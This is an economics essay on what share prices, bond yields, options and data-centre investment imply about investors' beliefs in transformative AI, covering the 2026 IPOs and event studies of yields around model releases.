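SpaceX is the most extreme case so far. Founded in 2002, it makes rockets, runs the Starlink satellite network and now owns the AI developer xAI. It went public on June 12, 2026 at $135 a share, raising $75 billion in the largest IPO in history (CBS News, *SpaceX shares soar following record-breaking $75 billion IPO*, 2026). The offer price valued the company at $1.78 trillion, so the public initially bought only about 4% of it. The shares closed their first day at $161.11, which valued the company at $2.1 trillion (Gioino, *Live updates from SpaceX IPO debut*, 2026).

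Investors who bought SpaceX shares before the listing had already made enormous gains. The British investment trust Scottish Mortgage held a stake worth £151 million after its 2018 investment and £3 billion in March 2026, according to interactive investor's *SpaceX IPO*, though later purchases may account for part of the increase. Fortune (2025) reported that a sale of insiders' shares six months before the listing valued SpaceX at $800 billion, less than half its value at the offer price, but the addition of xAI explains some of that jump. For investors who bought at the offer price to make ten times their money, SpaceX would have to be worth almost $18 trillion. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the company has accumulated losses of $41.3 billion since 2002, so the offer price depended almost entirely on future profits.

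### One price, several probabilities

Suppose a breakthrough would create a social gain worth $50 trillion today. If the firms behind it keep 2% of that gain, it adds 0.02 × $50 trillion = $1 trillion to their value. If they keep 20%, it adds $10 trillion.

Suppose investors value a dollar equally in every future, and the prospect of this breakthrough adds $1 trillion to share prices. The probability they assign to the breakthrough is then $1 trillion divided by the company value it would create.

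| Share of the gain that listed firms keep | Company value after a breakthrough | Probability implied by a price of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1 trillion | 100% |
| 5% | $2.5 trillion | 40% |
| 10% | $5 trillion | 20% |
| 20% | $10 trillion | 10% |

A low share price may mean that investors doubt a breakthrough will happen, or that they are certain it will but expect most of the gains to go to customers. A forecaster cannot tell which from the price alone. Listed share prices also leave out any gains that go to private firms, which makes the probability even harder to infer.

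### Could AI firms keep far more?

AI developers and chip makers might keep more of the value they create than past innovators did. Few companies can afford the computing power to train the most capable models, and a small number of chip makers supply nearly all of it. A developer could also use its models to run its own businesses instead of selling access to them, taking over the profits of existing firms and the wages of their workers in addition to its share of any new wealth. If the models also sped up the developer's own research, competitors might never catch up, and its profits would avoid the yearly decline that Nordhaus assumed.

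Several developers sell similar AI models, and customers can switch between them easily. Anyone can also download open-weight models and run them on rented computers. As long as open-weight models are nearly as good as the best ones, developers cannot charge much more than it costs to run a model.

In the simplified formula, the share of a breakthrough's value that reaches shareholders depends heavily on the length of the developer's lead. The discount rate is again 9%. Nordhaus's figures correspond to the first row and the middle column.

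| Owners' initial share of the gain | Share halves every 7 years | Every 3.5 years | Every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 3.3% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| 25% | 12% | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 24% | 16% | 5.8% |

If developers started with half of the gains and their share halved every year, they would end up with less than 6% of the total. On a social gain of $50 trillion, their gains would be worth $2.9 trillion, compared with about $12 trillion if their share halved every seven years.

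Cheap models would hurt chip makers less, and might even help them, because people tend to use more AI when it costs less, and every use needs computing power. Nvidia's large part in recent stock market gains shows that a supplier can capture a great deal of value. But high profits on chips give rivals and large customers a strong reason to develop competing chips. To turn AI share prices into probabilities, a forecaster therefore needs evidence on how long such profits last, such as how quickly the price of a given level of AI performance falls after the first company reaches it.

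## What can bond yields add that share prices cannot show?

A government bond pays the same number of dollars whoever profits from a new technology, so its price depends on how much investors value a future dollar (the stochastic discount factor) and whether they trust the government to pay. A share price combines the value of a future dollar with a forecast of profits, which depends on how much of a breakthrough's value shareholders keep. Bond yields can help a forecaster separate the two. Long-term yields are far lower than they would be if investors were confident that a fast, widely shared transformation would come within a few decades. They are much less informative about a small chance of one. Economists also disagree about whether good news about AI should raise or lower yields.

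A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns by holding it until it matures, so the yield falls when the price rises. The argument about AI concerns real yields, which are yields after subtracting inflation. Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS, are US government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields measure the real return directly.

### Why expecting riches, or extinction, should raise interest rates

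People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save today, and many would rather borrow. People who expect to be dead in ten years have no reason to save either. In both cases there are fewer lenders, so borrowers have to offer a higher interest rate. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, conclude that real interest rates should rise whether investors expect AI to bring abundance or extinction. In the standard theory,

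r = ρ + δ + g/σ − v/(2σ²).

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction and *g* is the expected growth rate of consumption. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, *σ*, measures how willing people are to shift consumption from one year to another. The variance of growth, *v*, lowers the rate because people save more as a precaution when growth is uncertain. In the simplest models 1/σ equals relative risk aversion, so a risk aversion of 2 means a *σ* of 0.5.

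Chow and colleagues define a transformation as global economic growth of more than 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate. The table shows the real interest rate assuming an impatience of 1%, no uncertainty and no chance of extinction. Economists usually put *σ* between 0.2 and 2.

| Willingness to shift consumption (*σ*) | Rate at 2% growth | Rate at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 16% |
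| 1 | 3% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 61% |

A 1% yearly chance of extinction would add one percentage point to every number in the table. Uncertainty about growth has a smaller effect. If growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about the postwar US figure for consumption, the last term lowers the rate by about 0.01 points when *σ* is 1. A standard deviation of 10 points would lower it by half a point, or by two points if *σ* were 0.5. Two points is still small next to the effect of 30% growth, but it could hide a milder boom of the kind that Wachter and Wachter infer from AI investment.

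Under the formula, share prices can fall when investors expect a boom, depending on *σ*. A share in the whole economy, whose dividend grows as fast as consumption, has a price-dividend ratio of 1/(*r* − *g*). If *σ* is 1, *r* − *g* is 1% at any growth rate, so the share costs 100 times its dividend whether investors expect growth of 2% or 30%. If *σ* is 0.5, the ratio falls from 33 to about 3 as expected growth rises from 2% to 30%. A higher chance of extinction also lowers the ratio. The real interest rate would rise in all these cases.

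### Does the link hold in the data?

Several earlier studies found that growth and real interest rates were only weakly, or even negatively, related. Chow and colleagues blame the way researchers measured real rates. Most subtracted an inflation forecast based on past inflation from the yield on an ordinary bond. In September 2023, that method would have put expected US inflation at about 3.7%, when professional forecasters expected 2.7%, an error of one percentage point in the real rate.

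Chow and colleagues found that higher real yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada preceded faster economic growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years. For a wider comparison, they collected professional forecasts of long-term inflation and growth in 89 countries over about 30 years, and adjusted yields for the risk of government default. Countries with higher expected growth had higher real rates, and when forecasters raised their growth expectations, real rates tended to rise. Chow and colleagues also used surprises in the value of new patents, as Kogan and colleagues measured it, to argue that higher growth expectations cause higher rates.

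Over a year or two, a central bank that keeps real rates too high slows the economy, so high rates go with low growth. Chow and colleagues therefore rely on long-term rates.

This evidence supports the direction of the effect for ordinary changes in growth. It is weaker than the number of observations suggests, because the decade-long periods overlap and the US data on inflation-linked bonds begin only in 1999. None of the countries grew at anywhere near 30%, so the size of the predicted rise in rates depends on the theory.

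### Distant timelines, an inefficient market, or a modest chance

In January 2023, Chow and colleagues argued that because real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. An investor who was sure of the second explanation could profit by betting that long-term rates would rise, without having to guess which company would win. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper makes the same theoretical argument.

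Real yields have risen since then. In a March interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the 30-year real yield at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. The 30-year yield had reached about 2.95% by September 24, according to Kotok's *The Scott Bessent Trade* (2026). The 10-year real yield was 2.91% on December 2, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). The formula gives roughly these rates for 2% growth when *σ* is 1.

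Halperin concludes that investors are not strongly confident that 30% growth is coming soon. He thinks it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expect growth of 5% rather than the usual 2% or 3%.

The word "confidence" matters because unlikely futures have little effect on the price of a long-term bond. Suppose that *σ* is 1, impatience is 1% and growth is 2%, but growth may jump to 30% ten years from now and stay there. If it does, people will be almost 500 times richer after 30 years, and a dollar then will be worth almost nothing to them. The price of a bond that pays one dollar in 30 years therefore falls by only about the probability of the jump, so a 5% chance lowers it by about 5%.

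| Chance of the jump | Price today of one dollar in 30 years | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.7 cents | 3.00% |
| 5% | 38.6 cents | 3.17% |
| 10% | 36.6 cents | 3.35% |
| 25% | 30.5 cents | 3.95% |
| 50% | 20.4 cents | 5.30% |
| 100% | 0.2 cents | 21.67% |

A 10% chance of the most explosive growth that economists usually discuss would raise the 30-year yield by about a third of a percentage point. Normal movements are much larger. According to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026), the yield on ordinary 30-year US bonds rose by a full point between February and October 2026. Investors could therefore give a transformation a 5% or 10% chance without any visible effect on long-term yields. This is a third answer to the dilemma, alongside distant timelines and market failure.

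A share in a company that might make the breakthrough is far more sensitive to it than a safe bond is. For the hypothetical firm priced at $348 in the first section, the breakthrough accounts for 72% of the share's value. It accounts for only 2.5% of the value of a safe bond, because the bond pays the same amount whether or not the breakthrough happens.

### What yields did when companies released new models

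The level of interest rates depends on government borrowing, central banks and much else, so Andrews and Farboodi look at how yields changed around news about AI. The July 2026 version of their study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major new model. They tracked yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after.

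Long-term yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks after the release. Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before it. Some outsiders had early access to the models, which may explain the timing. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

Andrews and Farboodi used forecasts from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events, to separate the releases that impressed people from those that disappointed them. They looked at the question of when someone will announce the first general AI system. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. Yields fell clearly around those 17 releases and did not change significantly around the others.

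Thirty dates are few, and other news moves bond yields every day. Andrews and Farboodi used two main tests to check whether the falls could be chance:

- In the permutation test, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and compared the changes in yields around them with the changes around the real releases. This test is valid if the timing of releases within a year is effectively random.
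- In the time-shift test, they kept the release dates in place but moved the whole history of yields forward or backward by up to 199 trading days. This allows for patterns in the timing of releases, such as one company hurrying to answer another. It also requires 199 days of later data, so they had to leave out releases after July 7, 2025.

Each test produces a p-value, the probability of seeing a change at least as extreme as the one observed if AI releases had no effect on yields. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Testing many maturities makes it more likely that some p-values will be low by chance, so the table shows p-values corrected for this.

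| Releases | Trading days on each side | Permutation test | Time-shift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| Forecast moved earlier | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| Forecast moved earlier | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| Forecast moved later | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Forecast moved later | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

Across all releases, the 30-day result is not significant in either test. The 15-day result is significant only in the permutation test, and its p-value there rises to 0.078 after a further correction for having tried two windows. The evidence is stronger for the releases that brought forecasts forward. In the 15-day window, the more the forecast date moved earlier, the more yields also tended to fall, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for the 10-year TIPS yield. This relationship was no longer significant in the 30-day window.

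Leaving out any single release made little difference, even the one on March 14, 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and shook the bond market. Without certain pairs or trios of releases, the results lost significance, though yields still fell. The falls in long-term yields remained significant when Andrews and Farboodi drew their random dates from days with central bank meetings, inflation reports, bond auctions or big technology conferences.

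The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares, by contrast, mostly moved no more than usual around the same releases. Borri and colleagues found that the shares most exposed to AI beat the least exposed around releases, so the stock market did react to some extent. But someone watching only the broad market would have missed a reaction that shows up in government bonds, which have no direct connection to AI.

### What the fall means in the simplest model

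If investors respond to AI as Chow and colleagues suggest, a fall in yields means they expect less growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Assuming a relative risk aversion of 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculated that the average release would have lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, or both by smaller amounts. The second number is twice the first because the formula multiplies growth by risk aversion. Changes in uncertainty appear to have played little role.

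Across 30 releases, these numbers add up to 1.47 percentage points of lost growth or a fall of 2.93 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. Both are hard to believe. Losing that much growth would wipe out most of ordinary growth, a strange response to impressive new technology. For the yearly chance to fall that far, investors must have started with a chance of at least 2.93%, or about 59% over 30 years. Real yields would then have been high before the releases, but in January 2023 they were low. Andrews and Farboodi also find the numbers surprisingly large and think it is natural to look for other explanations.

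Bond yields could rule out the explanation that they fell only because investors became less worried about extinction or less hopeful about limitless abundance. Ordinary Treasury bonds and inflation-protected ones (TIPS) would both be worthless to investors in either future, so a change in the chance of such a future would change both prices by the same proportion. But long-maturity ordinary bonds gained value relative to TIPS, which means something else must have changed too. Investors may have lowered their expectations of inflation.

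### Open and closed models moved yields in opposite directions

Andrews and Farboodi's main sample contains only closed models, whose developers do not release the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2025) adds open models, whose weights anyone can download. It covers 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open and 24 closed, and measures changes from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after it.

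| Change in 30-year yield | Ordinary Treasury bonds | TIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Closed releases | −0.13 to −0.18 points | −0.07 to −0.10 points |
| Open releases | +0.11 to +0.15 points | +0.07 to +0.09 points |

When Björkegren pooled all the releases, the average change was close to zero. This casts doubt on the cumulative effects in the previous section, since open releases may have offset much of the effect of closed releases on yields. The fall after closed releases is more reliable than the rise after open ones, which Björkegren could not clearly distinguish from the general trend in several checks.

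Open and closed releases moved Metaculus forecasts by similar amounts, so it is hard to attribute the contrast in yields to AI progress itself. Björkegren suggests that open models may lead more companies to borrow and invest, or that investors expect different people to gain from them. He found no consistent difference in yields by a model's quality, its country of origin or whether forecast dates moved earlier. This last result conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main finding. Their sample runs several months longer and includes fewer open models, but a result that depends this much on the choice of releases is fragile.

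Long windows are another weakness, because unrelated news can arrive within them. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, used windows of only three days. They used four models to estimate the natural rate of interest from bond prices. This is the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. On average, the estimates rose by 1.16 percentage points from their lows in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025. In the windows around 26 AI release dates, they fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points.

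The shorter windows therefore confirm that yields fell around releases of closed models, and show that the releases do not account for the rise in real yields this decade. News about government deficits accounts for only about a fifth of that rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle. They concede that investors may learn about AI more gradually, through earnings calls, rumours and everyday use, in which case release dates would miss most of the effect.

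By their estimates, the real yield for the five-year period starting five years ahead fell by about 0.63 percentage points in total around AI releases, though this fall is not statistically significant. Their estimate of the natural rate fell by about 0.28 points. More than half of the fall in the yield may therefore have been in the extra return that investors demand for holding long-term or hard-to-trade bonds, which has no simple connection with expected growth.

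### Why good news about AI could lower yields

In the formula, *g* is the consumption growth expected by the people who set the price of safe bonds. Suppose that total consumption grows by 11% a year, but the households that buy bonds live on wages that AI is eroding and expect their own consumption to shrink by 1% a year. With an impatience of 1% and a *σ* of 1, the interest rate is 1% − 1% = 0. The economist Caleb Maresca built a full model of this idea. According to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the model's safe rate falls to nearly zero as growth rises from 2% to 11%, and the average return on shares above the safe rate rises from 6% to more than 20%. Bonds are valuable in this case because they protect against displacement risk.

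The direction of interest rates depends on how the model distributes the gains. Maresca's earlier model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), assumes that each household will control a share of the automated labour that depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households compete to build up wealth beforehand, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%. The later model also assumes that investors expect AI to automate most human work, but it implies rates close to zero.

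Yields could also fall without anyone becoming poorer. Wealthy people save a larger part of their income than others, and they own most shares. Andrews and Farboodi describe a 2026 model by Ricardo Caballero in which an AI boom enriches these people, who then save more. The extra saving lowers interest rates, which helps keep AI share prices and investment high. If this is right, high share prices and low yields have the same cause, and a forecaster should not count them as independent evidence.

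In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest that good news about AI makes US government debt safer. They start from official estimates that if productivity grew by 0.1 percentage points a year less for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue, while its mandatory spending, such as pensions and health care, would fall by only $43 billion. Faster growth has the opposite effect, so owners of Treasury bonds are betting on growth. They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would make the government's debt worth $1.3 trillion more, an increase of about 4%, after allowing for the rise in interest rates that faster growth would normally bring.

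Their estimate of how far yields would fall is uncertain, as they give both 0.7 and 1.01 percentage points for the same scenario. The fall also depends on what Congress does with any windfall from AI. Congress spent much of the late-1990s budget surplus on tax cuts in 2001 and 2003, and could do the same again.

Andrews and Farboodi's data give this explanation little support. If US debt had become safer, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper, but its price barely changed around the releases. Corporate bond yields fell too, which safer government debt would not directly explain. But AI news may change investors' views of how risky companies are, so the corporate evidence is hard to interpret.

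None of these explanations accounts for why yields did not rise around the 13 releases that pushed forecasts later. If good news about AI lowers yields, bad news should raise them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not really bad news, based on another Metaculus question, whether human-level AI will arrive before 2040. The forecast probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around these 13 releases and 1.3 points around the other 17. Most of these changes came in 2022 and 2023, before the forecast passed 95%, so they are weak evidence about later releases.

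Some economists also doubt that growth must raise rates, even if everyone shares in it. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". People tire of more of the same goods, but AI might create new kinds that they value highly, such as cures for diseases. A dollar would then remain valuable however rich people became, so they would still want to save. Chow and colleagues accept this exception. They also accept that growth need not raise rates if people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, because growth that lifts everybody equally would not make them more satisfied. Extinction risk would still raise rates in both cases.

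AI can also raise yields through the enormous loans needed to build data centres, largely regardless of how rich people expect to be. An investor quoted in Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) put yearly spending at $750 billion to $850 billion. In *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026) expect the borrowing to be large and persistent, and to affect interest rates partly through companies' long-term bonds, one of the main channels. Lenders have to absorb these bonds as well as the government's, so yields rise. Some of the increase in real yields during 2026 may therefore reflect AI companies' current spending, which does not show that bond investors believe the spending will pay off.

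| Possible effect of good news about AI | Real yields | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Most people expect to be richer | Rise | Households save less |
| Companies borrow to build data centres | Rise | Companies issue more long-term bonds |
| Bond buyers expect to lose income | Fall | Investors demand a higher return on shares |
| Wealthy shareholders save more | Fall | Total saving rises |
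| US government debt becomes safer | Fall | Insurance against a US default becomes cheaper |

Several of these effects could operate at once and partly cancel out. Christensen and Rudebusch found no support in saving rates or forecasters' inflation expectations for any of the explanations they considered for the fall around AI releases. Federal Reserve officials also disagree. Governor Barr has raised his estimate of the long-run real interest rate because of higher productivity, while Fed Chair Kevin Warsh argues that AI will hold down inflation and so allow lower rates.

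### Are yields a cleaner signal than share prices?

Bond yields are better evidence than share prices of whether investors expect a transformation that makes most people much richer within the life of a bond, because a forecaster who uses yields does not have to guess which companies will win, how long their profits will last or how much of the value will go to private firms. Yields indicate that investors do not consider such a transformation likely. In the simple model, a 50% chance of 30% growth starting in ten years would raise the 30-year real yield by more than two percentage points, and opposing forces would have to be very large to hide that increase.

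Share prices are better than bond yields for detecting a small chance of a breakthrough, because such a future can account for most of a share's value but hardly any of a bond's. Low yields are therefore not evidence that investors underweight the right tail. They are consistent with investors believing that a transformation has a 5% chance, or that it is likely but will leave ordinary savers worse off. The measured reactions to AI releases do not show which of these investors believe, because the fall in yields has at least three plausible explanations and disappears in one sample that includes open models.

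Bond yields can also indicate roughly when investors expect a boom, because bonds, unlike shares, mature in known years. If investors expected growth to take off in the late 2030s, the 30-year real yield should rise well above the 10-year yield, whereas a surge of borrowing for data centres could raise both yields. In late 2026 both were about 2.9%, although the most recent figures are from different months. Investors do not appear to be confident of a boom in any particular decade before the 2050s.

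## What do AI company valuations say about the capability investors expect?

AI company valuations show that investors expect these firms to earn far larger profits than they do today, but not how capable they expect AI to become. A likely but modest success can support the same share price as an unlikely transformation of the whole economy. Option prices and data on companies' investment can each provide part of this information, but only with additional assumptions.

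### What AI companies are worth

| Company | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Just under $4 trillion | Share price, November 12, 2026 |
| Microsoft | About $4 trillion | Share price, November 12, 2026 |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | $2.1 trillion | Close of first trading day, June 12, 2026 |
| Anthropic | $1.5 trillion | Offer price, November 18, 2026 |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | Target for a private share sale, December 2026 |

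These values change quickly. Wealth Professional's *Options traders brace for US$280 billion Nvidia swing* reports that shortly before Nvidia's August results, options traders expected the shares to move by 5.4%, or $280 billion, which implies a company value of about $5.2 trillion. Ehsan (2026), in *Nvidia Is Back Below $4 Trillion, and Microsoft Just Passed It*, reports that the shares fell sharply in November on news of boardroom turmoil. AI shares then recovered some of their losses, and the S&P 500 closed at 7,404 on December 1, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026).

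*AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Nvidia's revenue was $96 billion in its latest reported quarter, up 106% in a year. At $4 trillion, the company is valued at about ten times its yearly sales at that pace. If slightly more than half of its revenue is profit, its price-earnings ratio (its value divided by its yearly profit) is about 19, which investors often pay for ordinary companies.

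Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is much more expensive. Its revenue grew twelvefold to nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and reached $11.5 billion in a single quarter after that, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). A value of $1.5 trillion is about 33 times annual sales at that quarterly pace. If shareholders want a return of 10% a year and receive no dividends, the company must be worth $3.9 trillion in ten years. At 20 times earnings, that would take an annual profit of $195 billion, more than four times its current annual sales pace.

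Reported values for a company going public can differ depending on which shares are counted. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) put the top of Anthropic's target at $1.02 trillion, while ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026) put it at $1.4 trillion. The first figure probably leaves out shares that employees and investors have a right to receive later. A forecaster who used it would underestimate the company's value by more than a quarter.

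Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its initial range of $70 to $78, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that investors had earlier expected a valuation of $2 trillion. OpenAI had also reduced its target, but that is only the price it hopes to get, so it is weaker evidence of investors' beliefs than a market price.

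SpaceX's filing for its listing describes a possible AI market of $26.5 trillion a year. According to Wachter and Wachter, $22.7 trillion of this is an outside estimate of the entire digital economy in 2026. They treat the total as a ceiling, not a forecast. The figure shows the size of the opportunity SpaceX wants investors to consider, but not how likely investors think it is.

The Bank of England warned in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) on November 26 that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which made trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread. It also linked swings in asset prices to uncertainty about how much AI investment would turn into earnings. According to *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026), in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, the Bank thought share prices still looked high on some measures after recent falls and depended heavily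 on technology companies earning the profits investors expect from AI. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI developer that then spends the money on the chip maker's products. The investment raises both the chip maker's sales and the developer's valuation, so a forecaster who treated these as separate signs of demand for AI would count the same investment twice.

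### One price, many beliefs

Suppose $900 billion of a company's value comes from the chance of an AI breakthrough. If we ignore risk and the time investors have to wait, many combinations of probability and payoff fit that number.

| Chance of a breakthrough | Company's value if it happens | Yearly profit needed at 20 times earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $3 trillion | $150 billion |
| 10% | $9 trillion | $450 billion |
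| 3% | $30 trillion | $1.5 trillion |

A company could earn $150 billion a year by selling excellent software tools. To earn $1.5 trillion, nearly 5% of US GDP, it would probably need AI that does a large part of the economy's work. An observer who assumed the wrong payoff could be wrong about the odds by a factor of ten.

Accounting for time and risk widens the range. If the breakthrough is ten years away and investors want 3% a year just for waiting, the three probabilities rise to about 40%, 13% and 4%. If investors also value a dollar received after a breakthrough at half as much as an average dollar, because they expect to be rich by then, the probabilities double to 81%, 27% and 8%. If they instead value it at twice as much, because they fear displacement, the probabilities fall to 20%, 7% and 2%. The same $900 billion is therefore consistent with probabilities from 2% to 81%.

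Nobody can observe the $900 billion either. Nvidia already earns large profits, and investors might pay $4 trillion for it because they expect those profits to last even without a breakthrough. A forecaster has to estimate what the company would be worth if AI improved only gradually, then attribute the rest of the $4 trillion to the breakthrough.

### Can long-dated options separate these beliefs?

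In principle, call options, which let their owner buy a share at a fixed price (the strike), could separate the three beliefs, even though all three imply the same share price. For example, a firm might be worth nothing without a breakthrough, and an option might let its owner buy the whole firm for $6 trillion once the outcome is known. If the firm has a 30% chance of being worth $3 trillion, the option is worthless. With a 10% chance of $9 trillion, it is worth 0.10 × $3 trillion = $300 billion. With a 3% chance of $30 trillion, it is worth 0.03 × $24 trillion = $720 billion.

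Option prices also give probabilities more directly. Suppose an investor buys a call with a strike of $100 and sells one with a strike of $101. The pair pays $1 if the share ends above $101 and nothing if it ends below $100. The cost of the pair in dollars, plus interest, is the market-implied probability that the share ends above about $100.

*Tail SP 500 Call Options*, a post by Sapphire on the forum LessWrong, applies this sort of reasoning to AI. When Sapphire wrote it, the S&P 500 stood near 6,100, and investors could buy index options expiring in December 2030. Sapphire argued that calls with strikes of 10,000 to 12,000 were extremely cheap for anyone who expected rapid AI progress. If the index reached 14,000 by the end of 2028, the 12,000 call would return about 100 times its cost and the 10,000 call about 55 times.

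At those multiples, the two options cost about 20 and 73 points. Dividing the 53-point difference by the 2,000 points between the strikes gives a market-implied chance of 2.6%, or about 3% with interest added, that the index would end 2028 above roughly 11,000.

One reply to the post put the market-implied chance of a profit on the 12,000 call at 1.8%. By Sapphire's count, the index had doubled in 4.3% of four-year periods since 1927, or about four of 93 overlapping periods. The options might have been too cheap, but four partly overlapping periods are very little evidence. Also, if investors value a dollar half as much after the market has doubled, a market-implied chance of 1.8% fits a belief of 3.5%. The index has since risen by about a fifth, leaving it far below the strikes.

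Options on AI companies cost more than options on the whole index. With Nvidia at $147, the call with the highest strike, $300, would have paid only about ten times its cost if the shares tripled within two years. According to some of the replies, Nvidia's shares can soar as long as companies keep buying AI chips, whether or not the technology transforms anything. The index would soar only if AI helped most of the economy, companies adopted it within a few years and the transition was not too disruptive. Comparing the two kinds of option could therefore help a forecaster distinguish a boom for AI suppliers from a broader economic boom.

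In practice, the main obstacle is that options expire too soon. Sapphire found that options on individual companies usually lasted no longer than about three years, while a breakthrough may be ten years away. Suppose investors give a firm a 3% chance of being worth $30 trillion in 2036. If good news raised that chance to 10% by 2028, the firm would be worth $3 trillion. A call expiring in 2028 with a strike of $6 trillion would still pay nothing, so it would be cheap even though investors thought a $30 trillion valuation was possible. Such options help measure how much investors expect to change their minds before the expiry date, but not how large the eventual payoff might be.

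The prices are also noisy. One reply to Sapphire warned that dealers' buying and selling prices for these options were far apart. Boyer and Vorkink's results suggest that demand for lottery-style bets can also push up the price of options on individual shares. The market-implied chance of a huge gain may therefore be too high.

No published study appears to have used long-dated options to distinguish a likely modest breakthrough from an unlikely enormous one. *Option-Implied Signals and Crash Risk* (2026) instead tests whether the prices of options on US shares predict returns and crashes. It finds that they contain useful information, but that the relationships change over time. The standard signal stopped working over long horizons between 2023 and 2026. Individual investors have also bought many more short-dated options with extreme strikes since 2020, so a method that worked on older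 data might fail now.

The shortest-dated options are useful only for short-term questions. In August, traders expected a 5.4% move, down from 6.5% before Nvidia's results in May and below the average move of 7.4% over the previous 12 quarters. Traders seem to have found Nvidia's earnings more predictable, which has little to do with whether they expected a breakthrough.

### What companies' investment implies

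Wachter and Wachter estimate the size of a breakthrough from companies' investment instead of their share prices. They begin with capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which build most AI data centres.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $155 billion | $226 billion | $381 billion | $755 billion | $1,090 billion |
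| Relative to US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for 2026 come from the companies, except Microsoft's, which comes from analysts. Wachter and Wachter estimated the 2027 figure from contracts, leases and other commitments, since none of the companies had published formal guidance. For comparison, the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5% of GDP.

The next step is to work out how productive AI would have to be to justify this spending. In the model, the amount of equipment a company wants is proportional to the productivity of its AI business, so if productivity triples, the company wants three times as much.

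Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete each year and that companies spent just enough in 2022 to replace it. The five companies therefore started with $155 billion / 0.25 = $620 billion of equipment. If productivity multiplies by *X*, they have to expand from $620 billion to *X* times that amount, and also replace a quarter of their equipment each year for four years. Total spending from 2024 to 2027 is then

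620 × [0.25 + (X − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × X] = 620 × (1.75X − 0.75).

The table and the 2024 figure give total spending of $2,452 billion. Solving for *X* gives about 2.7, so AI productivity has to become about 2.7 times as high as before the boom for the investment to break even. This is a revealed-preference argument, because it infers what managers believe from what they do.

The result does not depend much on the uncertain 2027 estimate. If spending stayed at $755 billion that year, *X* would still be about 2.4. If equipment lost 15% of its value each year instead of 25%, *X* would be about 2.2.

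### From the investment to a range of futures

The 2.7-fold jump would add only about 5% to GDP by 2030, because the AI sector made up 3% of the economy before the boom. Wachter and Wachter therefore consider further jumps of the same size. They assume a 50% chance of another jump in 2029 and again in 2030, with companies learning of each chance a year earlier.

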